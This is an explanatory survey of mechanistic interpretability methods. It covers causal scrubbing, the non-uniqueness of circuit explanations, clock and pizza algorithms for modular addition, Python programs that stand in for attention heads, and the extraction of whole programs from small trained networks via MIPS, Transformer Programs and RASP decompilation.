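The average error is still 3, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Shuffling all the outputs would have raised the error to about 4.4, so the test was capable of detecting damage. The analyst could catch the mistake by checking the individual errors, half of which changed, or the average squared error, which rises from 9 to 13.5. This kind of cancellation can happen only in a network that already makes errors, because a swap can't reduce an error of zero.

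A hypothesis can also pass because it is too vague. If its only node is "the network outputs its answer to the question", the analyst can swap whole outputs only between inputs with the same correct answer. The average loss stays the same, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. Too much detail has a similar effect. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that depends on particular names at six positions in a text. Probably only one text in the dataset fits, so the procedure can only swap it with itself.

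Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two hypotheses whose nodes compute the same functions of the input. For example, suppose a node records whether x + y is even. One analyst thinks the network adds the numbers and checks whether the sum is even. Another thinks it checks whether each number is even and compares the results. Both accounts treat the same inputs as interchangeable, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score. To test the accounts against each other, the analysts would have to add the intermediate steps as nodes, x + y in one account and the two separate checks in the other.

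Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of this problem. An early account of the parentheses network left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start. It still recovered 88%, and that score alone didn't show that the check was missing.

An incomplete explanation can look complete if it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Redwood Research proposes letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most. The opponent could add the missing components, and the author would have to account for the result.

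### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the standard tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example uses two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They compared two strategies.

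In the circuit-first strategy, the analyst looks for parts of the network that can do the task alone, then works out what each neuron computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed all the logic gates that its activations could represent. For example, a neuron whose activation is A + B has the value 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one input is 1, and 2 if both are. It computes "A or B" if the analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "true", but "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5. Later neurons need interpretations that fit the analyst's choice. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

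The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula and looks for groups of neurons that match its steps. Of 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in the network, the researchers tried two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both had alignments with an IIA of 1, for a total of 159. The researchers then repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with two to five neurons per hidden layer.

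| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Test | perfect accuracy and consistent gates | IIA of 1 |
| Explanations of the XOR network | 45,543 | 159, from two formulas |
| Median with two neurons per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with five neurons per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | none | under 2% |

The algorithm-first counts are much lower, but neither strategy reliably gives a unique explanation. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation did not produce a unique one either. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

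These totals overstate how many different algorithms there are, because the same formula in two places counts as two explanations. An analyst who cares only about the formula should count the formulas that passed, and in the XOR network both of those tested did. The task is also unusually easy to fit. Apart from small random noise, there are only four inputs, so a formula has to give the right result for just 16 pairs of base and source. A task with more varied inputs would rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

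### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a richer task that works like adding hours on a clock face. If the numbers wrap around at 12, then 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that small transformers learn this task in more than one way. The two known mechanisms give the same answers, and both place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

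The clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is the position of 2. A network has to multiply to do this, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and doubling this angle also gives 420°. But the midpoint is closer to the centre than the original points are, and the farther apart the two numbers are on the circle, the weaker the signal. For a candidate answer c and an angle w per step, the contributions to c's logit are proportional to:

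clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The table shows four pairs whose correct answer is 2.

| Pair | Clock signal for 2 | Pizza signal for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the pizza signal vanishes. If the numbers wrap around at an odd value such as 59, no two are exactly opposite. A network can also use several circles with different step sizes, so that a pair with a weak signal on one circle has a stronger signal on another. The network can then answer every question correctly with either algorithm.

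Final answers alone don't distinguish the two algorithms, so an analyst can hold the sum fixed and measure how the right answer's logit changes with the difference a − b. The logit stays level for the clock but varies for the pizza. The analyst can also compare the effects of small changes to the vectors for a and b. The pizza uses only the average of the vectors, so equal changes to either have equal effects, but in the clock the effects generally differ.

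*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks switch sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as network width and attention strength vary. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless describes the pizza and clock networks as using one algorithm at a higher level. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number below 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. In a pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, neurons in one group that respond strongly to a number also respond to the numbers about 4 above and below it. Each such group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one. A clock network has the same pattern. Whether the two networks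 use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

### Deciding when two interpretations are equivalent

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two models' interpretations are equivalent, without first describing either model's algorithm.

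1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's internal activations into another's.
3. For each of the two models, record a 1 if it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat n times and add up the results to get s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

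If both models always resemble their own variants more, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If each comparison goes either way equally often, s/n is 1 and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count its elements. Each algorithm had 100 network versions, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of versions of the same algorithm scored high. Pairs from different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting version averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects broad similarities in approach.

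Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. An analyst might therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. But two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high when compared with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

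The method requires a reliable circuit first, since it creates variants by altering everything outside that circuit. It also compares two networks, so it cannot distinguish between two formulas for a single XOR network.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

An analyst who claims to have found the algorithm that a network uses has a serious problem if an incompatible account passes the same tests, because the evidence then supports both equally. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for researchers who want a single answer, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those it would otherwise leave out.

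They also present a pragmatic alternative: several explanations can be acceptable if they predict and control the network equally well. Physicists accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. The XOR network offers some support for this view. Each formula had a perfect alignment, so each correctly predicted the result when the researchers swapped the values of its own variables, and an engineer could use either one to control the output.

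The comparison with physics works only if the rival accounts agree wherever someone will use them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take the pragmatic side but warn that explanations that fit the available data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Their title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend reporting how uncertain an explanation is and testing it against specific alternatives. At a minimum, an analyst should run the same method on a network with random weights to check whether it also produces an explanation there.

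The clock and pizza accounts both predict the right sum for every pair of numbers, but only the pizza account predicts that the network's signal weakens when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle. Someone who wants to know where noise or damage is most likely to cause errors therefore needs to know which account is true.

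## Writing code that stands in for one component

An analyst can test an account written as a program by running the program in place of part of the network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did something similar by hand in *Curve Circuits*. They worked out how an image model detects curves, built a small network from that account, and found that its neurons responded to curves much as the originals did. Language models can now write programs to replace every attention head in a network, so deciding what a successful replacement shows is harder than writing one.

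### Every case needs an answer

Take the role label "attends to the last comma". As a Python function, it might look like this:

```
def last_comma(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = zeros(n, n)      # row: current token, column: token it attends to
    for i in range(n):
        commas = [j for j in range(i + 1) if tokens[j] == ","]
        target = commas[-1] if commas else 0
        attention[i, target] = 1
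    return attention
```

The label doesn't cover tokens before the first comma, so this function makes them attend to the first token of the text. It also lets a comma attend to itself, and it gives the last comma all of the attention instead of most of it. Any of these three choices could be wrong.

Some choices in these programs are accidental. *ViewLLM* (Hayes, Andreas and Li) includes an early program in which words attend to their grammatical partners. The program assumes that every word is one token, so if the tokenizer splits a word in two, every later link is in the wrong position. A prose account would have hidden this mistake, but in code it lowers the score.

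Prose can also stand in for a component, but only if another language model reads it and predicts how active the component is. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using a transcoder with 32,768 features. This raised the loss about as much as setting the layer's output to zero. Only 32 features should be active on any token, so wrongly switching on 1% of the rest adds more than 300 active features. The predictions wrongly switched on about 20% of the inactive features, and a correction that removed many of these errors also removed some correct predictions.

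### From attention maps to Python

In June 2026, Hayes, Li and Andreas published *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, which covers all 1,664 attention heads in four models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT, an older model that also attends to later tokens. Their method goes as follows:

1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record each head's attention map, a matrix with one row for each current token and one column for each token it could attend to.
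2. Give a language model a summary of the largest weights and ask for a Python function that turns a sentence into such a matrix. The function may call standard language tools, including a grammar parser.
3. Check that the function runs, score it, and show the language model its best and worst cases. The language model then revises the function once.
4. Keep whichever version scores better on held-out stories.
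5. For each head, search all the programs written for that model and choose the one with the highest overlap score.
6. Replace the head's attention matrix with the program's output while the network runs.

The whole library cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

### The overlap score

To compare a real matrix A with a program's matrix B, the researchers used intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, B_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, B_ij)

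Suppose a text has three tokens and the program always attends to the first.

| Current token | Real attention | Program | Sum of smaller values | Sum of larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The score is 2.4 / 3.6, or 0.67. Because every row sums to 1, the score equals f / (2 − f), where f is the share of the attention in the right place, here 0.8.

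With the best program for each head, the average score was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. For a single head, these scores would mean that the program puts 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention in the right place, respectively. An appendix to the paper gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. Programs fitted BERT less well, but in every model they beat uniform attention and attention to random tokens.

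A program can score highly and still miss the most important thing a head does. One of the prompts that Hayes, Li and Andreas used describes head 0.1 of GPT-2 small on a sentence about a girl called Lily. Nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself, so a program that always attends to the current token would fit the sentence very well. But Wang and colleagues found that head 0.1 is one of the duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. Suppose that in a text of 20 tokens the head attends to itself 19 times and to an earlier copy once. That program would score 19/21, or 90%, but miss the one case that matters to the circuit.

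### Replacing a quarter of the heads

The researchers replaced heads with programs in order of overlap score, highest first, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, or about 0.15 more loss per token. Putting a simple positional pattern into only 5% of TinyLlama's heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Programs with higher overlap scores did less damage, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model, so the score is a good guide to which replacements will do little harm.

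The programs came from children's stories, but the researchers also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. Replacing 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy. But each set had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, and the tests could miss a modest loss.

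As a control, the researchers sorted the programs into six categories and gave each replaced head a random program from a wrong category. The table shows accuracy after they did this to 25% of the heads.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 32.3% |
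| ARC-Easy | 25% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% | 36.8% |
| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

With the wrong programs, the two larger models did little better than guessing on most tests. Performance therefore depends on the pattern in these heads. The categories overlap by more than the researchers' own limit, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been partly right. If so, an entirely wrong program would do more damage than this control shows.

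### Programs written for other heads

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), the best-scoring program was one the language model had written for a different head. The same was true of 703 of TinyLlama's 704 heads. Choosing each head's program at random from its model's library would match about one head per model with the program written for it. The actual number was six in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama.

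The programs written for a particular head averaged 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, compared with 61% and 67% for the best programs in the library. Most of the success therefore came from searching a large library, not from the language model's analysis of each head. The chosen programs can still be right, since many heads behave alike and a good general rule should fit several of them. But the language model wrote each program's special cases to match another head's examples. If a special case rarely affects the score, its presence in the code is little evidence that the new head treats that case the same way.

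Choosing the best of 704 programs also favours those that fit the text by chance, so an analyst should score the chosen program again on text that wasn't used to select it.

### Heads that the network can do without

A replacement can also succeed because the network barely needs the head. Some models answered slightly better after a few replacements, and Hayes, Li and Andreas suggest that the replacements may have acted like pruning, the removal of unneeded parts. Deleting the same heads would test this, but they instead used a positional pattern and programs from the wrong category as controls.

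The suggestion is plausible because many heads spend most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, so these heads output almost nothing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating such heads barely changes accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Programs that attend to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, so replacing the best-fitted heads first probably means replacing many that do little.

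The attention pattern alone doesn't show which heads are idle, so the analyst has to delete a head and measure the result. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the first token was a useful sign of an idle head in Llama and GPT-2, but that other model families needed different measures. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that handle several kinds of input, removing some heads improved performance, while removing others with similar scores for this kind of attention harmed it.

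The wrong-program control cannot replace this check. If a head always attends to the first token and copies nothing from it, the right program has the same effect as deleting the head. A program that attends to the previous token instead makes the head copy something at every position, which may disrupt later layers. The wrong program would then do far more damage than the right one, even though the right one contributes nothing.

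Programs can also be compared with a fixed attention pattern that ignores what the text says. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) took the heads whose attention varied least between texts and replaced each with its average attention pattern. In a model with 144 heads, replacing 25% after training raised perplexity by 8.2%. This shows that a network can tolerate many replacements that contain no rule about words or grammar. It does not show that averages beat programs, because the model, the text and the choice of heads all differ from those behind the 16% figure. Researchers should credit a program's linguistic rules only if it outperforms the head's own average pattern.

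Li and colleagues also found a difference that perplexity barely showed. Halfway through training, they either fixed the attention patterns of the same low-variance heads or deleted those heads, then let the model adapt. With half the heads affected, perplexity rose by 2.5% with fixed patterns and 3.0% with deletion. In another experiment, with a quarter of the heads affected, models had to recall values paired with earlier keys. With 64 pairs, the model with fixed patterns scored 54.4%, while two pruned models and the ordinary one scored between 26% and 29%. The heads were still useful with their attention fixed. But the altered model did much better than the ordinary one, so the result doesn't show that fixed patterns reproduce what the ordinary model does.

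### What stays neural

The code replaces only part of an attention head. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, a head's output at position i is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij × W_O W_V x_j

The program supplies the attention pattern A, but the trained matrices W_V and W_O still determine what the head reads and writes, and x_j is still the vector that earlier layers computed for token j.

Two heads can therefore share a program and have opposite effects, like the name movers and negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found heads that help a model complete the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" by turning features for "small" into features for "large". A program that describes only where these heads attend would leave out this reversal.

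Rules can describe both where an attention head attends and what it promotes. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used a separate score for each to derive rules from the head's weights. They found rules such as "if a Canadian city came earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'", with another rule making an exception for Montreal. About 100 rules described most of the features they tested in GPT-2 small well, though the fit was generally worse in later layers. They tested whether the rules predict when a feature is active, but did not run the rules in place of the heads.

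The programs also start from the text, whereas a head starts from the vectors that earlier layers produce. If a program calls a grammar parser to find the subject of a sentence, it may predict the head's attention correctly without explaining how the network found the subject. Patching an earlier head can also change where an induction head attends, but a program that reads only the text will give the same pattern as before. To account for how the head's input is produced, researchers would need a program for the whole network, or at least for every component that supplies that input.

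An MLP layer doesn't move information between positions, so a formula can replace all of it. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) did this in *SymTorch*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then searched for formulas connecting them. Replacing four layers, chosen because they mattered least, raised perplexity by up to 3 points. The formulas did better than skipping the layers. Keeping the original layers but compressing their inputs and outputs in the same way raised perplexity nearly as much at most settings, so most of the increase came from the compression. Each of the 32 inputs mixes many activations, so even a short formula may be hard to understand.

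### Checklist for a stand-in program

- Score the program on text that played no part in writing or choosing it. Score rare cases separately if the component's role depends on them.
- Delete the same components and repeat every test. If deletion does equally well, the successful replacement is no evidence for the rule in the code.
- Substitute wrong programs, and also the component's own average behaviour. The right program should beat both.
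- List what stayed neural, including the vectors the component receives and whatever it copies or writes. The code does not explain those parts, however well the altered network performs.

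## Extracting a whole program from a trained network

Code that replaces a single attention head still relies on the neural parts around it, while a program for the whole network must compute the answer from the network's input alone. Researchers have extracted such programs only from small networks that had each learned one well-defined task, such as adding binary numbers or copying a list. They have worked with recurrent networks, transformers designed to be readable and, most recently, ordinary transformers.

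### From a recurrent network to Python

A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the current item, y_i is the output, and f and g are small networks. If the hidden state takes only a limited number of values, the network is a finite state machine. A table that lists the next state and the output for every case then describes it completely. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that finds this table and turns it into Python. For the addition of two binary numbers, it works as follows:

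1. Train networks of various sizes and keep the smallest one that makes no errors on a test batch. For this task, a hidden state of two numbers is enough.
2. Simplify the weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to bring as many weights as possible to zero or another whole number.
3. Collect the hidden states from many runs. Here they fall into four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four possible values of two bits.
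4. Try all 24 ways of assigning 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters, and keep the one that gives the shortest program.
5. Write out the table and look for the shortest formula that reproduces it.

One of the two bits turns out to be the output and the other the carry. Both depend only on how many ones there are among the old carry and the two input bits:

| Number of ones | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|
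| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With clearer variable names, the program is:

```
def add(s, t):                            # lowest bit first
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        out = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]         # 1 if an odd number of them are 1
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        result.append(out)
    return result
```

This is column addition as taught in school. The network learned it from examples, and MIPS recovered it without any hint about carrying.

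When a task involves integers, the hidden states may lie on a regular grid. MIPS has a component called the integer autoencoder that converts such states to whole numbers. For example, the gaps between the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the states as 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2 and work with the whole numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, with at most three attempts to write each program from short lists of examples. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. It is also more informative about the tasks than about the networks, because GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the networks.

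MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy, because even a few wrong entries in the table prevent it from finding a formula. It also failed when a network stored a continuous quantity, as in tasks where the correct output is the most frequent number so far.

Some of the successful programs are hard to read. The one for bitwise AND, which should output 1 only when both current bits are 1, keeps two variables between steps and updates one of them with a six-clause formula. Working through the cases shows that the values kept from the previous step never affect the output, so `c and d` would give the same answers. The shorter version is a better program for the task, but it doesn't describe the states that MIPS found in the network.

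The choice of coordinates in step 2 also matters. When that step is skipped for a network that sums the last five numbers, the extracted program has five interlocking updates with constants such as 190 and 480. When the step is included, the program extracted from the same network stores the last five numbers in five variables and outputs their sum.

Michaud and colleagues also translated the adder into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the program correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. The proof applies to the program, while the evidence that the network agrees with the program still comes from tests.

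### Transformers built to be read

A transformer doesn't pass a single state from step to step, so it needs a different kind of program. In RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, a select operation determines which positions attend to which, and an aggregate operation combines the values found there. Together they perform the role of an attention head, while element-wise operations perform that of an MLP layer. The Tracr compiler can turn a RASP program into a transformer, but recovering a program from a trained transformer is much harder.

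In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen made it easier to extract a program by restricting the transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) summarises the design. The residual stream has a separate slot for each variable, such as the token or its position. With m variables that can each take k values, the vector at a position has m × k entries, of which m are 1 and the rest are 0. Each component reads selected slots and writes its output to a new slot instead of adding it to the old ones. During training, the choices of which slots to read are probabilities that gradient descent can adjust. Once these choices are fixed, each component corresponds to a piece of code.

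An analyst can examine such code with an ordinary debugger. But the networks had trouble with longer inputs, and for many tasks training failed to find a perfect program, even though a person could have written one within the same restrictions. *Learning Transformer Programs* also acknowledges that the learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

In January 2026, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, presented the Discrete Transformer, which is meant for arithmetic. Each slot in its residual stream holds a single number. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP normally takes two numbers and returns one. The output is a weighted sum of the slots. Training starts with soft choices and gradually makes them all-or-nothing. The extraction then has three steps:

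1. Check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and search for a formula that fits them.
3. Start from the output, drop the slots with negligible weight, and replace each remaining slot with its definition until only the input is left.

For example, one network learned to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With c for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to:

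m = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (c − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56m + 0.17c + 0.10p + 0.07p

Multiplying this out gives roughly 0.99c + 0.99p − 2cp + 0.01, and rounding the coefficients gives c + p − 2cp, which is exactly right for all four pairs of bits. The variable p appears twice in the last line because two heads copy the same bit, a detail the short formula leaves out.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for balanced parentheses, 67% for division by three and 2% for a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. On five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, the typical error was below 0.01.

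Program length depended heavily on network size. Programs for summing the last two numbers ranged from 22 to 108 lines, because larger networks contained several components that did the same job. A small penalty on the output weights shortened one of these programs from 78 lines to 22. A long program is therefore weak evidence that the task needs a complicated algorithm.

The restrictions also limit what the network can learn. A small network failed to learn to tell whether the number of ones among the last three bits is odd when its MLPs took two inputs, but succeeded almost perfectly when they took three. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, and the inputs in these experiments normally had only ten items.

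Restrictions on a network can determine which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of the previous and current numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally takes the previous number and adds the amount, if any, by which the current number exceeds it. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the MLPs, the network instead learned a head that attends to the larger number and copies it. Restricting the network is useful to someone who wants a particular kind of algorithm, but it means that the extracted program may not resemble what an ordinary transformer would learn.

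### A program from an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers of the GPT-2 type with standard training. They wrote them in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses softmax attention as real transformers do. Every program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. It can then use four operations:

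| Operation | Result | Counterpart in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select(q, k, op=A)` | a score q(i)ᵀ A k(j) for each pair of positions | match between query and key |
| `aggregate(s, v)` | an average of v, weighted by the softmax of the scores | what an attention head collects |
| `element_wise_op(v, f)` | f(v(i)) at each position | MLP layer |
| `project(v, op=A)` | A v(i), added to the logits | final matrix |

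The matrix A is readable because its rows and columns usually stand for tokens or positions. For example, if A gives a high score only when the query and key are the same, the program has `k == q`.

One network learned to copy a list of distinct numbers. Leaving out some special rules for the markers at the start, middle and end of the text, its program is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
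2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(a2, op=(inp == out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(favour the end marker))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Apart from the special rules, this is the induction circuit. Lines 1 and 2 are the previous-token head, whose output is `a1`. Lines 3 and 4 are the induction head, and line 5 makes the token it retrieves the prediction. The table follows the program on the list 14, 23, 6:

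| Position | Token | a1 | Where a1 equals the current token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | – | – | not scored |
| 2 | 14 | start marker | – | not scored |
| 3 | 23 | 14 | – | not scored |
| 4 | 6 | 23 | – | not scored |
| 5 | separator | 6 | special rule leads to position 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | separator | position 3 | 23 |
| 7 | 23 | 14 | position 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 23 | position 5 | end marker |

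At position 8 the match leads to the separator, so no number gets a high score and the constant in line 6 gives the end marker the highest one. The numbers are all distinct, so there is never more than one match to choose from. A procedure found this circuit without an analyst having to recognise the pattern.

Nothing in the program depends on the length of the list; for example, "the previous position" means the same in a list of 5 numbers as in one of 70. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Huang and colleagues asked whether transformers that generalize this way contain such programs.

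### An exact translation that is far too long

The first step is to translate the entire network into D-RASP. In the first layer, each position's vector is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line. The head's output also splits into a token part and a position part, which the next layer can treat as new variables.

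Layer normalization gets in the way. It rescales a vector before a component reads it, by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the parts of the vector together, so one part's contribution changes whenever another part does. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant, γ′:

(x − mean) / standard deviation × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

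If this doesn't change the network's outputs, each part contributes separately and the translation is exact. This has been proved for GPT-2-type networks.

The exact program is usually very long. In a network with four heads per layer, the heads multiply the number of variables by five and the MLP doubles it, so each layer multiplies it by ten. Two variables become 20 after the first layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer needs a `select` line for every pair of the 2,000 variables before it, so the four heads need about 16 million lines. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the complete program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

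### Pruning and replacing

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the millions of lines by starting with whole heads and MLPs and attaching a trainable gate to every connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. They then split the surviving connections into finer paths and prune again, and finally prune the individual terms of the attention scores in the same way. They learn the constants for layer normalization at the same time.

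Both networks trained to identify the most frequent letter yielded equivalent three-line programs. The first line averages the tokens seen so far, which gives the share of each letter. The second uses these shares as logits, and the third converts the logits into a prediction. After the string "bab", the letter b has twice the share of a, so the program predicts b.

The last step replaces learned parts with primitives from a library, such as `k == q` or an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. The researchers accept a replacement if the program still matches the network closely enough. In the published programs, only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations are primitives. A reader has to interpret the others from tables of numbers or from sample inputs and outputs. In the program for sorting a list, for example, the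 attention scores come from a learned table. The scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one, so each number attends mainly to the one that should follow it.

A program must match the network on at least 90% of inputs to count as a success. For most of the algorithmic tasks, an input matches only if the program and the network make the same top prediction at every scored position. If errors at different positions were independent, a program for outputs of 50 tokens would need to agree with the network on about 99.8% of tokens. But a program can still pass if it is wrong on an entire class of inputs, as long as that class makes up less than a tenth of the test.

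Making a program more readable can also make it less accurate. For one of the two published networks that learned to count from one number to another, the match fell from 94% to 86% when the researchers substituted the primitives. For a network that finds the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings, it fell from 92% to 80%. In both cases the pruned network meets the criterion but the final program doesn't. A second network for each task did yield a final program that meets it.

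### Which networks gave up a program

The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Besides the algorithmic tasks, they used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced parentheses. For these, the network had to list every symbol that could come next.

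| | Generalized to longer inputs | Program found | Did not generalize | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a program were binary addition, copying a string with repeated symbols, and deciding whether the number of ones is even.

The researchers trained many networks for each task, and these figures describe only the one that generalized best. Success can be rarer among ordinary training runs. Of ten counting networks that differed only in their random starting weights, one generalized and one yielded a program.

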